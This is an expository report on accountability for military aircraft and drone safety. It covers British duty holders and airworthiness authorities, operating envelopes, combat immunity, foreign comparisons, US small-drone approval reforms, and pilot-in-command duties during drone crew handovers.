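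Duty holders owe a personal legal duty of care to the people under their command, to others who come into contact with their aircraft and to the wider public. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, prosecutors can charge individual Crown servants but not the ministry itself, because it is part of the Crown. The duty-holder system makes it easier to identify the person who had the duty, but it does not create that person's criminal liability, and a crash alone does not make a duty holder guilty of an offence.

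Other commanders keep their own duties of care under the common law and the 1974 Act, so the system adds a person who must answer for air safety without relieving anyone else of responsibility.

### The engineer who answers for the design

A duty holder answers for only part of an aircraft's airworthiness. A separate official, the type airworthiness authority, is personally accountable for the design of the type. This official works for the ministry's equipment organisation, not the service that flies the aircraft, and is usually an engineer of at least group captain's rank or the civilian equivalent, though one rank lower is enough for certain drones.

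This engineer receives authority through a chain of personal letters. The Military Aviation Authority's *Delegation of Airworthiness Authority and Notification of Air Safety Responsibility* sets the rules for them. The Defence Secretary delegates to the chief executive of the equipment organisation, who writes to the director general for air, who writes to a two-star director, who writes to the type airworthiness authority. The chain again includes a two-star tier, which had disappeared above Baber.

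The letters are not transferable, so a successor needs a new one. A letter expires if the issuer does not review it within a year. If the issuer leaves, the letter lasts at most another six months. These rules prevent letters from staying in force after people have lost track of who issued them.

The type airworthiness authority can delegate most of the work to subordinates, who get their own letters. But the authority must personally authorise the type's safety assessment, chair the panel that reviews the type's safety and decide which subordinates are competent to hold letters. For larger or riskier drones, the authority must also personally authorise the submission that proposes the drone's regulatory category, which determines how much scrutiny it gets.

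Recipients should accept a letter only after judging that they can do the job with the resources they have. This looks like an answer to an old problem, that a director can be ordered to fix something without being given the money or staff to do it. The campaign website's page *Airworthiness delegation* reproduces a letter from the early or mid-1990s in which Air Chief Marshal Michael Alcock told a director to "take immediate action to restore the situation" if anything cast doubt on an aircraft's airworthiness.

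How much protection the present rule offers depends on whether anyone feels able to refuse a letter. An engineer who does so is telling a superior that the team is too small, and is probably also turning down the job. On the twentieth anniversary of the accident, the ministry's equipment organisation, now part of the National Armaments Director (NAD) Group, published *Remembering Nimrod XV230* (2026), in which its director of engineering acknowledged "significant resource challenges" and insisted that they must not distract from safety.

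### Whether duty holders have the power they need

Duty holders have some power to make an aircraft safe. Each one appoints a senior operator to check flying standards, a chief air engineer to check engineering standards and a manager for the aircraft's continuing airworthiness. But the aircraft's designers, many of its maintainers and the people who set budgets usually work for somebody else.

The Military Aviation Authority's *Notification of Authorized Amendment* (June 2015) changed the article on the grounds that duty holders were "more accountable" for safe operation than for airworthiness or maintenance, because they had "no authority over the standards" to which other people did that work.

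The change lasted only a few weeks. The Military Aviation Authority restored the old text in a second notice, explaining that the amendment of 18 June had gone through "without appropriate consultation" because of an internal oversight. It did not claim that the reasoning behind the amendment was wrong. Nobody seems to have explained at the time how a duty holder could answer for maintenance standards that somebody else controlled.

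In its 2011–12 response to the MAA External Audit Panel, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) recognised that it needed to clarify the division of responsibility between duty holders and the organisations that support them. Its 2017 amendment, this time made after consultation, stated that duty holders answer for continuing airworthiness, which means keeping each aircraft fit to fly, while the type airworthiness authority answers for the design. The current article also limits the duty holder's responsibility where an approved outside organisation does the maintenance. The duty holder must then oversee the work and check its results, but does not answer for every repair as if his or her own mechanics had done it.

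This arrangement is reasonable because duty holders answer for what they can inspect and refuse, even when they cannot control how someone else does the work. Similarly, a homeowner can't tell an electrician how to wire a fuse box, but can ask for the test certificate and leave the power off until it arrives.

Operating duty holders should have "access to all the levers necessary" to manage the risk, but other officials control budgets, one of the most important levers. If a budget decision would undermine safety, the duty holder should record a formal objection, which remains visible in the planning process, including to the regulator, for as long as it stands. If the objection fails, a named official of at least two-star rank must take responsibility for overruling it.

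Most importantly, the rule lets duty holders whose objections are overruled refuse to accept the resulting risk. A budget official can refuse to pay for a new fuel valve, but cannot make the duty holder fly the aircraft without it. The duty holder can stop routine flying, and the official will then have to explain why the fleet is grounded.

So duty holders have strong power to stop flying but little power to make improvements. Stopping would have saved XV230 if somebody had understood the danger and been willing to ground a fleet in the middle of two wars. It is less useful against the kind of slow decline described in the 1998 warning, in which each cut is too small to justify stopping.

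### When a commander goes outside the envelope

The duty holder sets an operating envelope for the aircraft. It covers the roles the aircraft may perform, the training its crews need, the procedures they must follow and the technical limits in its release to service (the document that permits the service to fly it). On operations, an operational commander may use the aircraft within that envelope at their discretion, subject to the laws of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and orders from superiors. The duty holder remains responsible for the risks of flying the aircraft, but not for the risk that the enemy shoots it down.

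An operational commander may also go outside the envelope if the operation requires it. The duty holder's responsibility and accountability for the risk of operating the aircraft end where the commander's order exceeds the envelope. *Civil Aircraft Airworthiness Information and Procedures* (2022), from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, contrasts this with military-registered aircraft operated by civilian organisations, for which a single accountable manager answers for the risk to life and can never transfer that accountability.

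In an emergency, the commander authorises the flight and justifies it to the duty holder afterwards. If the commander can foresee the need, he or she should consult the duty holder or a deployed representative first. If the duty holder agrees that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, the envelope expands to include the new activity and the duty holder owns the risk. If the duty holder does not agree, the commander may still go ahead, but has to accept the risk and record the reasons.

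If the two officers seriously disagree, the duty holder can take the matter to the commander of the British contingent or to the Chief of Joint Operations, who runs British operations overseas. Any of the three can refer it to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces.

Flights outside the envelope should go on for the shortest possible time, until the duty holder expands the envelope or the flights stop. The Military Aviation Authority regards 72 hours as the longest reasonable period, "save in the most exceptional of circumstances". The figure is in a footnote, and nothing happens automatically when the time runs out, so it is more a guide than a limit.

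Ministers originally wanted tight control of emergency permissions. Blackburn, writing for *The Spectator*, quotes the Defence Secretary as saying that the services' assistant chiefs, "not those who fly the aircraft at the front line", would be responsible for emergency clearances. The current article allows a commander in the field to exceed the release to service, but only if there is no time to request a change, and the commander must notify the authority that issued the release.

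### A drone, a patrol and a village

An invented example shows how this works for an unmanned aircraft. A British detachment abroad flies a two-tonne surveillance drone. Its operating envelope excludes icing conditions, because ice on the wings could bring it down. On Monday, the operational commander learns that a patrol will need the drone on Tuesday night. Icing is forecast, and the drone's route passes over a village of 600 people.

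The commander has a day to plan, so this is not an emergency. She consults the duty holder's representative, who gives the following estimates:

- The chance that ice brings the drone down during the flight is 1 in 50.
- If it comes down, the chance that it lands in the village is 1 in 20.
- If it lands in the village, the chance that it kills somebody is 1 in 5.

Multiplying these gives a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing a villager. If it kills only one person, and each of the 600 is equally likely to be the victim, the risk to any particular villager is 1 in 3 million.

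The representative also suggests flying around the village, which would mean 40 fewer minutes of watching the patrol. If the duty holder approves the flight on that condition, the envelope includes the new route and he owns the risk. If the commander decides that the patrol cannot do without those 40 minutes, and the duty holder will not approve the direct route, she can order it anyway. She then owns the risk and must record why she took it. The duty holder can object all the way up to the Chief of the Defence Staff, but doesn't seem to have the power to stop the flight.

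Tuesday's flight goes well, and the commander wants to repeat it every night. Under the 72-hour guide, the flights would end on Friday. The limit matters because if she continued for a year in the same conditions, each villager's risk would rise to about 1 in 8,200, which is above the civilian regulator's suggested ceiling of 1 in 10,000. A risk that was reasonable to take once for an urgent purpose would have become permanent without anyone assessing it as such.

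If the drone ices up and crashes on Tuesday, the commander must explain the decision to fly. If it crashes because a mechanic left a bolt loose, responsibility is less clear. Read literally, the article ends the duty holder's responsibility as soon as the drone leaves the envelope. But the loose bolt has nothing to do with the ice, and the duty holder was responsible for the aircraft's condition at takeoff. It would make more sense for him to answer for the bolt and for the commander to answer for flying the drone over the village. If the enemy shoots it down, the operational chain was responsible for that risk from the start.

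The example also reveals a weakness in the article as it applies to drones. In describing commanders' general authority to use aircraft, the article requires them to consider the risk to life "of the forces under their command". On a manned aircraft, those forces include the crew. When nobody is on board, most of the people in danger are villagers. The duty holder has a duty of care towards the wider public, but the commander can take the decision away from the duty holder. The laws of armed conflict still protect civilians, but they mainly cover attacks, not crashes of surveillance aircraft.

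### What British courts will examine

Whether a court could second-guess commanders and duty holders depends partly on combat immunity. Under this doctrine, nobody can sue the government or its soldiers for negligence in the course of fighting. The UK Supreme Court considered how far the doctrine extends in *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013).

The case arose from deaths and injuries among British soldiers in Iraq. One group of claims arose after one British tank fired on another in 2003. The claimants argued that the ministry should have provided equipment to identify friendly vehicles and better training in recognising them. Other claims concerned soldiers killed in lightly armoured Land Rovers by roadside bombs. The ministry asked the court to dismiss the negligence claims without a trial, partly on the grounds of combat immunity.

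The court refused by four votes to three. Lord Hope, who gave the main judgment, held that combat immunity should be interpreted narrowly, so that it covers actual or imminent fighting but not decisions about equipment and training made far from the battlefield, with time to think. He also warned judges not to impose unrealistic or excessively burdensome duties on the armed forces. The minority feared that the decision would lead to much litigation about how the country fights its wars.

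The judgment allowed the claims to go to trial without finding the ministry negligent, and the defendant was the ministry, not any particular officer. Even so, the judgment affects duty holders more than operational commanders. A duty holder who approves an envelope at a desk in England is doing the kind of preparation that the majority left open to review by the courts. A commander who sends a drone through icing cloud because a patrol is under fire is probably safe from a negligence claim.

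The court and the regulator use different tests. Under Regulatory Article 1020, the commander in the example owns the risk from the moment she orders the drone outside its envelope. Combat immunity depends on how close her decision was to the fighting. If she planned the flight calmly at headquarters a week ahead, she might own the risk and have no immunity for it.

### How other countries divide the work

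The US Air Force separates the engineers who estimate a risk from the official who accepts it, even for experimental aircraft. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL Airworthiness* (2017), the service's technical airworthiness authority delegates some powers in writing to an engineer at the laboratory. That engineer may authorise a flight only after another official has approved the test and accepted the remaining risk.

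Larger risks require acceptance by more senior officials. Under MIL-STD-882, the Department of Defense's standard for system safety, engineers rate the risk from each hazard as high, serious, medium or low, based on how bad the result would be and how likely it is. Defense acquisition policy assigns high risks to the top procurement official of the military department, serious ones to the executive in charge of a group of programmes, and medium and low ones to the programme manager. Representatives of the aircraft's users must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

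A drone fault that could kill someone on the ground falls in the worst category of severity. If the chance of this over the aircraft's life is just under 1 in 1,000, the risk is classed as serious. If it is just over 1 in 1,000, the risk is classed as high, and someone one level more senior has to accept it. This sends the worst risks to the most senior people, but it also gives a busy programme office a reason to prefer the lower estimate. Guarding against that is presumably one purpose of having an independent engineer. Officials also accept risks hazard by hazard, so a drone could collect a dozen medium risks, each validly signed off, without any one person having to decide whether the total was too much. A British operating duty holder, by contrast, has to consider the whole aircraft.

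Canada has separate authorities for operation, engineering and investigation. All three come under a senior Airworthiness Authority who, according to Canada's Department of National Defence, can issue, suspend or cancel airworthiness documents. Unusually, the investigator has equal standing with the other two. This matters because an investigator who reported to the officer who approved a design might hesitate to blame the design. The drawback is that no one below the head of the air force answers for the whole risk, including questions that involve both engineering and operations.

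Australia has taken its structure largely from European military rules, which borrow from civil aviation. Its Defence Aviation Safety Regulation requires approved organisations to have an accountable manager. The unit that operates an aircraft has one, and so do the organisations that manage its airworthiness and maintain it. An accountable manager must have the authority to ensure that the organisation can pay for its work and do it to the required standard. In principle, this addresses the British duty holder's difficulty over money, but an air force's money comes from a central budget, and an accountable manager can only spend what the service provides.

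| Country | What one person holds | What several people share |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The operating risk of a whole aircraft type, within its envelope | Design approval, budgets and decisions to leave the envelope |
| United States | Technical approval of designs across a service | Acceptance of risk, according to the size of each hazard |
| Canada | Supervision of the whole system, by the head of the air force | Operation, engineering and investigation |
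| Australia | Standards and resources within one organisation | The aircraft as a whole, which passes between organisations |

Britain has probably gone furthest in giving one officer a complete view of the danger, which the Nimrod organisation most obviously lacked. But none of these arrangements alone would have saved XV230. An American official cannot accept or reject a hazard that no engineer has listed, and a British duty holder who relied on the Nimrod safety case would have believed that the aircraft was safe. Naming someone gives that person a strong reason to read the safety case and ask awkward questions about it, but this works only if he or she knows enough about aircraft to notice when the answers are wrong.

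## Small drones and the transfer of approval to unit commanders

Appointing a duty holder, a type airworthiness authority and a team of engineers for a very light quadcopter would make little sense. Armed forces therefore check a drone less if it is light and stays away from people, and they leave more of the checking to the unit that flies it. Britain still requires its military regulator to agree before the first flight, but since July 2025 the United States has given much of the decision to unit commanders.

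### The British categories

Britain classifies drones by use as well as by weight. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1600* (tenth issue, November 2025) has Open, Specific and Certified categories, with subdivisions.

| Category | Main limits | Who answers for the flying |
|---|---|---|
| Open A1 | Under 250 g, in the pilot's sight, up to 120 m high | A responsible officer, at least an army captain or equivalent |
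| Open A2 | Under 4 kg, otherwise as A1 | A responsible officer, at least a lieutenant colonel or equivalent |
| Open A3 | Under 25 kg, otherwise as A1 | As A2 |
| Specific S1 | Under 25 kg, up to 2 km from the pilot, in segregated airspace | As A2 |
| Specific S2 | Any weight, height or distance | A duty holder |
| Certified | As S2, but too dangerous to fly without a certified design | A duty holder |

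Heavier drones must also stay further from people not involved in the flight. An A2 drone must normally keep 30 metres away, or 5 metres if the pilot selects a mode that limits it to jogging pace. An A3 drone must keep 50 metres away. Only S2 and Certified drones may fly over densely populated areas.

Drones below S2 don't have most of the posts that Britain created or strengthened after the Nimrod crash. They have no duty holder, type airworthiness authority, chief air engineer or organisation to manage continuing airworthiness. Nobody has to write a full safety case or a release to service for them. The lightest drones also have no senior operator to check flying standards.

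One responsible officer does a reduced version of this work. If a contractor flies the drone, the contractor's accountable manager does it instead, under a company approval that typically takes three to six months to obtain. The responsible officer sends the Military Aviation Authority a submission, based on a safety checklist, that covers the pilots' training, where they will fly, what the drone does if it loses its radio link, and which single failures could bring it down. If the drone will fly faster than 19 metres a second (about 43 mph), the officer must also explain what it would do to somebody it hit.

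A panel at the Authority then rejects the submission or issues a letter with conditions, normally within 60 working days. The letter lasts up to two years. A unit needs a special clearance to exceed the letter's limits, arm a drone, or practise flying one into the ground like an attack drone.

A responsible officer may manage risk to life only up to S1. A duty holder or an equivalent manager must manage any higher risk.

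The Authority expects that organisations with very little experience of drones will buy many of the lighter ones, and it refers them to ministry teams for advice. Their inexperience is the main weakness of the arrangement, because the panel depends largely on what the officer writes, and an officer who does not know that a type of battery tends to catch fire will not mention it. The limits on weight, distance and height at least reduce the harm such an omission can do.

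### What American colonels may approve

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went much further in the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a memorandum of 10 July. Commanders who are colonels or Navy captains may now buy, test and train with small drones (Groups 1 and 2, which weigh up to 55 lb) and grant them "authority to operate". The drones may be laboratory prototypes, commercial products or aircraft that soldiers have made, as long as they comply with the law on foreign components.

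These commanders may not delegate the authority further. A brigade commander can ask a lieutenant who knows about drones to compare five models, but has to make the decision personally. This is stricter than the ordinary rule on delegation, and should at least make it easy to find out who approved a drone.

Hegseth also told the military departments to set airworthiness requirements for unmanned aircraft, "exempting Group 1 and Group 2 UAS, with few exceptions". He did not list the exceptions, so the services had to decide how much engineering review to keep.

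The memorandum replaced a slow approval process. The Pentagon keeps a "Blue List" of approved drones, parts and software. According to Task & Purpose's *Expect to see more drones during training under new Pentagon rules*, a unit that wanted to fly anything else had to send a request up its chain of command to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which decided each case separately. Under the memorandum, the first general or admiral in the chain may approve large purchases of American drones and certify them for the list.

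### Authority to operate and flight clearance

An "authority to operate" is a cyber security approval, not permission to fly. The official who grants it accepts the risk that an enemy could use the drone's software or connections to steal data or get into military networks. A drone that is secure against hacking may still be unsafe to fly, so a flight clearance concerns whether it will stay in the air and what it might hit if it doesn't.

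The U.S. Army's *Department of the Army Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Cybersecurity Interim Guidance* (2026) has since exempted many small drones from needing authority to operate. A drone is exempt if it, its controller and its screens never connect to the department's network. A drone that does connect needs both authority to operate and a separate authority to connect. The guidance does not cover drones that collect intelligence. Colonels must still protect the data and coordinate radio frequencies with the local spectrum manager. *Army Issues UAS Spectrum Access Rules* (Smith, 2025) describes a separate Army directive on access to those frequencies. None of these permissions is evidence that a drone's motors are reliable.

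The Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) issues flight clearances for the Navy and Marine Corps after its engineers review an aircraft's design and intended use. NAVAIR's *AIRWorks* (2023), a briefing that predates Hegseth's memorandum, describes this process for drones outside its regular programmes. Most small ones get a "Category 3" clearance, meaning that their designers did not follow accepted aviation standards or that NAVAIR lacks the data to check. Their expected loss rate is worse than one per 10,000 flight hours or is unknown.

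For Category 3, the engineers assume that the drone will crash and set limits to protect people when it does. For example, crews may fly it only over empty or sparsely populated areas and may not deliberately fly it over anyone. The drone's owner or sponsor acknowledges in writing that it is likely to be lost, and whoever authorises the flights accepts the operational risk.

This division of work is sensible because a commander can find out who will be beneath the aircraft but cannot easily tell whether a motor will fail in the next hundred hours.

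The stages NAVAIR described for a new clearance add up to roughly six to nine weeks. Many common drones could fly sooner, under existing clearances that each covered a group of types. Armed drones needed an in-depth engineering review and a one-star officer's approval.

The U.S. Marine Corps kept the requirement for a flight clearance when it applied the memorandum through message 537/25 in November 2025. Any Marine with the right training may fly a Group 1 drone, but only under the current NAVAIR clearance. Group 2 drones also need a clearance and, in most cases, a specialist operator. A Marine colonel can therefore grant a drone authority to operate, but that does not replace the flight clearance.

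According to the same message, colonels may have to answer for breaking the law on foreign components. This warning concerns only where the parts came from, and does not make a colonel legally liable for every injury the drone causes.

### What the other services have kept

The Army has kept a form of engineering review but made it faster. Its Test and Evaluation Command issues "safety releases" for equipment that soldiers use in tests and experiments before the Army formally adopts it. Evaluators identify the hazards, check the precautions and estimate the risk that remains. Each release used to cover a particular unit, place and period.

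The command has published group releases for unarmed commercial drones on the Blue List so that units don't need to request new ones, according to Sumpter (2025), in *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*. It has also removed restrictive language from its releases and now rates each hazard both with and without precautions, and the unit commander can decide how much risk is worth taking to learn. For some equipment, the command waives the release.

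A release that rates the risk of a battery fire with and without a fireproof box gives a colonel evidence for deciding whether to approve the drone's use. If the command waives the release, the colonel still has the authority to approve it but has less evidence to base the decision on.

The Air Force changed less in the first weeks. The Department of the Air Force's January manual, *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Management* (2025), treats authority to operate, airworthiness, radio spectrum and flight approval as separate steps. Air Force Special Operations Command manages the airworthiness process, and squadron commanders name in writing the person who may authorise flights. Five weeks after the memorandum, the Department of the Air Force (2025) amended a companion manual, mainly on training and evaluation. The amendments removed no airworthiness checks and were due to lapse within a year.

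Before the memorandum, the Navy's drones went through the same NAVAIR process as the Marines'. The Department of the Navy now uses a single portal to record the purchases and authorities to operate that colonels and captains approve. If officials use it well, they could notice when several units have bought the same faulty drone, which no commander could see alone.

The Department of War's new single manager for Group 1 to 3 drones directs their development, buying and fielding. It is not yet clear how much this manager will limit what a colonel buys locally.

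### Drones as ammunition

Hegseth wrote that small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes". He said they should be cheap and quick to replace, and that the services should account for them as consumables instead of durable property. Alex Lovett, a Pentagon official, compared them to a Diet Coke, because when you finish one you get another.

The old accounting rules had made soldiers afraid to fly small drones. Losing one, even in combat, could lead to a financial liability investigation, and the Army could dock the pay of a soldier it found liable. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s drone policy changes expected to help soldiers fly through red tape* reported that soldiers called one model the "flying FLIPL", after the initials of the investigation, and preferred to leave it on a shelf. Army officials later said that the rules were more flexible than soldiers believed. Even if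 they were, a soldier who expects to pay for a crash will still avoid flying the drone.

The U.S. Marine Corps distinguishes "attritable" drones, whose loss is acceptable, from "consumable" ones, whose loss is intended. Units may treat drones they buy or build themselves as consumable, but they must still report any accident that injures or kills someone, damages property, or destroys a drone they did not mean to lose.

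The comparison with munitions is convincing as an argument about property but much less convincing as one about safety. Armies expect to use up their shells, but they also take great care that shells do not explode while soldiers are loading them. A $500 drone that falls on someone does as much damage as a $5,000 drone of the same weight.

A Special Forces soldier at Fort Polk, Louisiana, was trying to disconnect a small pyrotechnic training charge from a drone indoors when the charge went off, cutting the soldier's face and arm and causing a concussion. According to CBS News' *Pentagon rush to counter drone threat may be undermining safety standards*, the investigator suspected that static electricity or radio energy had set it off. A badly secured relay switch may also have let current pass through the drone's carbon fibre frame. The charge had not received full "material release", the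 Army's formal finding that an item is safe to use as intended.

The investigator, a civilian explosives safety specialist, wrote that the Pentagon was in such a hurry that "basic explosive safety principles are being ignored". Colonel Allie Scott of Army Special Operations Command replied that this appeared to be the investigator's opinion and not based in fact. One accident is not enough to settle whether the claim is true of the Pentagon as a whole, and CBS News did not report that anyone had approved this drone under the new powers. Still, most colonels would probably not have thought to ask whether the drone's frame could conduct electricity.

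Accident rates would help settle the argument, but no service seems to have published any for small drones since the memorandum. The Army's Combat Readiness Center told CBS News that nobody had asked it to investigate the Fort Polk accident. The center investigates only if the damage reaches a certain cost or somebody dies or is permanently injured. Damage to a cheap drone will rarely cost that much, so dozens of people could suffer concussions or broken bones without the center investigating.

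### Whether commanders know the risk

The case for the change is that commanders know more about the risk than officials in Washington do. Alex Miller, then chief technology officer to the head of the Army, told Task & Purpose that commanders would "understand the risk better and be able to act in good faith faster". A colonel knows much more than an official reading a request several levels up about who will fly the drone, how well they have trained and what lies around the range.

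Delaying approval also causes deaths, though it is hard to say how many. Miller said the Army's test requirements could delay a technology by up to a year. Hegseth claimed that drones caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine, so soldiers who have never trained with or against them would enter such a war at a serious disadvantage. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because they may have to explain themselves if they approve a dangerous drone and it has an accident, but nobody is likely to trace a death in battle to their decision to delay a useful drone two years earlier.

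The number of drones makes central approval even harder. The Associated Press' *Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills in Germany* reported in 2026 that the Army's training unit in Germany had 1,900 drones. In one exercise there, about half of a brigade's encounters with opposing troops began with a drone.

These arguments show that a commander should decide whether a flight is worth its risk, but not that the commander can estimate that risk. An infantry colonel may know nothing about lithium batteries or flight software. Hegseth also wants units to be able to update that software within hours, so a drone may behave differently a day after the colonel approved it.

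The Blue List's reviewers looked mainly for parts from hostile countries and weak cyber security. Someone who picks a drone from the list can therefore be fairly sure that it doesn't send data to China, but not that it is mechanically sound. The Army's group safety releases fill part of that gap.

Some of the risk also falls on people outside the colonel's command. The U.S. Army's *3rd Combat Aviation Brigade Innovates Airspace Management for Congested Battlespace* describes the problem of keeping thousands of small drones apart from helicopters at low altitude. An infantry colonel who accepts the risk that a drone will stray off course accepts it partly for another unit's aircrew, who may not have been consulted.

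Commanders may also be under pressure to approve. The Department of Defense plans to evaluate installation commanders on how well they integrate drones, and to rate contracting officers partly on speed. Hegseth wrote that "our major risk is risk-avoidance". A colonel who wants a drone for an exercise, and whose superiors want more drones, now decides whether it is good enough. The department's airworthiness policy for larger aircraft is meant to prevent this kind of conflict of interest.

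It would probably be better for engineers to assess each common type of drone once and publish its hazards, and for colonels to decide how to use it. This would take little time for drones that many units buy, but it works badly for one-off drones.

### A home-made drone falls on a soldier

Suppose a battalion workshop builds a 15 lb (6.8 kg) quadcopter to carry supplies. During an exercise, one of its arms snaps at a 3D-printed joint while it is hovering at 20 metres. The quadcopter falls on a soldier taking part and breaks her collarbone. Ignoring air resistance, it hits her at about 20 metres a second, with 27 times the energy of a 250-gram drone falling from the same height.

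The brigade commander, a US Army colonel, approved the drone. It was in Group 1, so it was probably exempt from airworthiness requirements, and it never connected to a military network, so it did not need authority to operate. The group safety releases did not cover it because they are for commercial models. The colonel could have asked the Test and Evaluation Command for a separate release, and an evaluator might have noticed the joint. Without that release, the colonel may have had no more evidence than a few successful test flights and the builders' assurance that the arm was strong.

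The colonel must explain to the next commander up why this was enough. The colonel's share of the blame depends on what he or she asked. Much of the blame is the colonel's if nobody load-tested the joint before the exercise and the colonel never asked whether anyone had, but most of it belongs to the builders if they invented a test result.

A Marine colonel would also have needed a NAVAIR clearance that covered the drone. The engineers might not have predicted that the joint would break, but a standard Category 3 clearance would have prohibited the crew from deliberately hovering over the woman below. If they did so anyway, they would be responsible for breaking that limit. Investigators would want to know who was supposed to keep people clear if she walked underneath unexpectedly.

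In Britain, the drone would probably belong in Open A3 if its design met standards similar to those for civil drones. A lieutenant colonel would be the responsible officer. The workshop could not simply start flying prototypes, because the Military Aviation Authority wants only qualified people in organisations endorsed for test and evaluation to do development flying. The officer's submission would have to explain how the builders knew the structure was strong enough and what would happen if one part failed. Losing any one arm is likely to bring a quadcopter down, so the panel would have had good reason to ask about the joints.

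The responsible officer would answer for whether the unit kept to the letter's conditions, and the pilot for the safety of the flight. The 50-metre rule might not have helped the soldier, because it protects people who are not involved, and someone taking part in the exercise may not count as uninvolved. Her safety would have depended on the briefing and on a cordon around the drone. The regulator's letter would not excuse the officer, but the panel ought to explain itself if it had endorsed a submission with no evidence about strength.

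The British officer would have had better evidence but might have waited 60 working days (about 12 weeks) for the letter, while the American colonel could have approved the drone that afternoon. If the brigade was leaving for a war in a month, that delay could matter more than a broken collarbone. But because the collarbone will heal and the drone was cheap, the Army's Combat Readiness Center might never investigate, and another brigade could print the same joint.

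## Who is in command of the aircraft in flight

Once a drone has taken off, one crew member makes the final decision on whether it is flying safely. The U.S. Air Force's *Flight Operations* (2021) defines the pilot in command as the crew member designated by a competent authority, "regardless of rank", to be responsible for operating the aircraft and to have final authority over it. The definition covers manned aircraft and large drones (Groups 4 and 5), while smaller drones have their own manual. GlobalSpec, which catalogues technical standards, lists a newer edition from January 2022, but this duty does not seem to have changed. Bordenave (2024), in *Aircraft Commander*, reminds transport crews of the duty and cites the same paragraph.

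### What a pilot in command can refuse

Pilots in command should not accept an aircraft that they suspect is not airworthy. A captain can therefore delay a flight even if a general has approved the aircraft's design. Crews normally get 12 hours off before flying duties. A senior officer may waive this, but the U.S. Air Force does not require the pilot in command to accept less rest. In an emergency that calls for immediate action, the pilot may break any flight rule as far as the emergency requires, and must then tell a supervisor and write an account, normally within 24 hours.

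Pilots still can't choose their own missions. They must also follow the instructions of the combatant commander, who directs US forces in the region. Suppose the commander wants a Reaper to watch a road 30 miles further north. The pilot can't refuse on the grounds that the road isn't worth watching, but can take a longer route to avoid icing or say that the aircraft doesn't have enough fuel.

Inside the control station, the pilot in command may also delegate a task but remains responsible for the crew's compliance with the manual. Britain applies the same idea to drones flown with video goggles. The Military Aviation Authority wants an observer beside the pilot, watching the sky without binoculars, because the goggles hide most of what is around the drone. The pilot is still responsible for the safety of the flight, even when only the observer can see a hazard.

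Remote operation probably weakens a pilot's right to refuse a little, because a commander who dislikes the pilot's decision may be able to replace the pilot mid-flight. A commander can't do this with a manned bomber, but another qualified Reaper pilot may be down the corridor. The replacement would have the same duty to refuse, but the commander might choose someone less likely to do so.

The US Air Force names a pilot in command even for aircraft it expects to lose, such as the BQM-167A, an unmanned aerial target. The target's remote pilot in command, who has the call sign "X-Ray", is responsible for coordinating the planning, preflight checks and flight, and for running the emergency checklist if the target malfunctions.

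### Handing the aircraft to another crew

Large drones can fly longer than their crews may work. The U.S. Air Force limits a crew to 12 hours of duty on an unmanned aircraft with a single set of controls and 16 hours on one with dual controls. The pilot in command may add up to two hours for unplanned delays. Many drone crews end their working day by briefing the next crew while the aircraft is still in the air.

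Both sides have duties in that briefing. On the Reaper, the U.S. Air Force makes the outgoing crew responsible for passing on faults and anything unusual, and the incoming crew responsible for making sure that somebody has briefed them. The briefing has to cover at least the following:

- weather, fuel and places to divert to
- the lost-link route
- the mission's objectives and the main risks
- what the aircraft is carrying
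- how the crew will communicate

This is a sensible way to share a duty because each crew has to act even if the other forgets. The two crews also have to talk to each other, unlike the two mechanics with one valve.

The incoming pilot in command decides whether it is safe to change crews, and can leave the old crew in control during an emergency. Before taking control, the incoming pilot must also know the state of the aircraft and the control station. That check might have prevented the accident in which an alternate recovery crew took over a Reaper with equipment they had not calibrated for it.

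When a launch crew hands over an aircraft, the launch pilot briefs the mission crew on open faults, how maintainers have configured the aircraft, and which checks the mission crew must make in flight. The mission pilot also reviews the electronic maintenance records before taking over. If the mission crew finds a new fault and has no electronic log, the launch pilot writes it into the aircraft's forms for them.

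Automatic take-off and landing by satellite complicates this arrangement. A mission crew in Nevada can now launch the aircraft, and the U.S. Air Force tells crews that they need a "mindset shift" away from the old split between launch and mission crews. But the pilot in command of the launch element is still responsible for reviewing the forms and relaying the faults, even for a satellite-controlled take-off. Because the forms have to be read at the airfield, one pilot may answer for the take-off and another for part of the information it depends on.

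### If the link fails during the handover

The U.S. Air Force's Reaper procedures do not seem to name who answers for the aircraft if the link fails while one crew is passing it to another. But the service's general manual requires a drone's control station to always show whether the link is working, which autopilot mode the aircraft is in and what route it is following. The route it would fly if the link failed must be on the screen or immediately available. The two crews should usually be able to tell from these displays which of them, if either, has control.

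The most reasonable reading is that the outgoing pilot remains in command until the incoming pilot has confirmed control. Otherwise, for a few seconds, nobody would be in command, or each pilot could say that the other was. If the link fails during the handover, whichever pilot is in command at that moment has to try to recover it, warn air traffic control and explain what happened.

The pilot in command may not be the one most to blame for an accident. Suppose the outgoing pilot has not updated the lost-link route for two hours, and it now runs through a thunderstorm. The incoming pilot takes control, the link fails ten seconds later, and the aircraft flies into the storm. The incoming pilot was in command but had no time to change the route. Much of the blame belongs to the outgoing pilot, who let the route go out of date. The incoming pilot deserves some too if the briefing left out the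 route and he or she did not ask about it.

The UK government's *RA1603 Issue 3*, which covers the Open A3 category, also has a separate regulation on handing over control. Even when two soldiers fly a drone from the same field, it needs to be clear which of them has control.

### One pilot and several aircraft

The U.S. Air Force lets a single pilot fly a Reaper with the sensor operator's seat empty when the aircraft is above 2,000 feet and outside critical phases of flight. If an aircraft needs so little attention for hours at a time, the same pilot might be able to look after several.

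Researchers who study how people control robots have a simple way to estimate this, called "fan-out". It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long one aircraft can carry on doing useful work before it needs attention again. Interaction time is how long the person then takes to deal with it. The estimate is:

Number of aircraft = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If each drone can operate without help for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the pilot's time, one pilot can handle five drones. After dealing with one drone, the pilot has 60 seconds before it needs help again, which is enough time to spend 15 seconds on each of four others.

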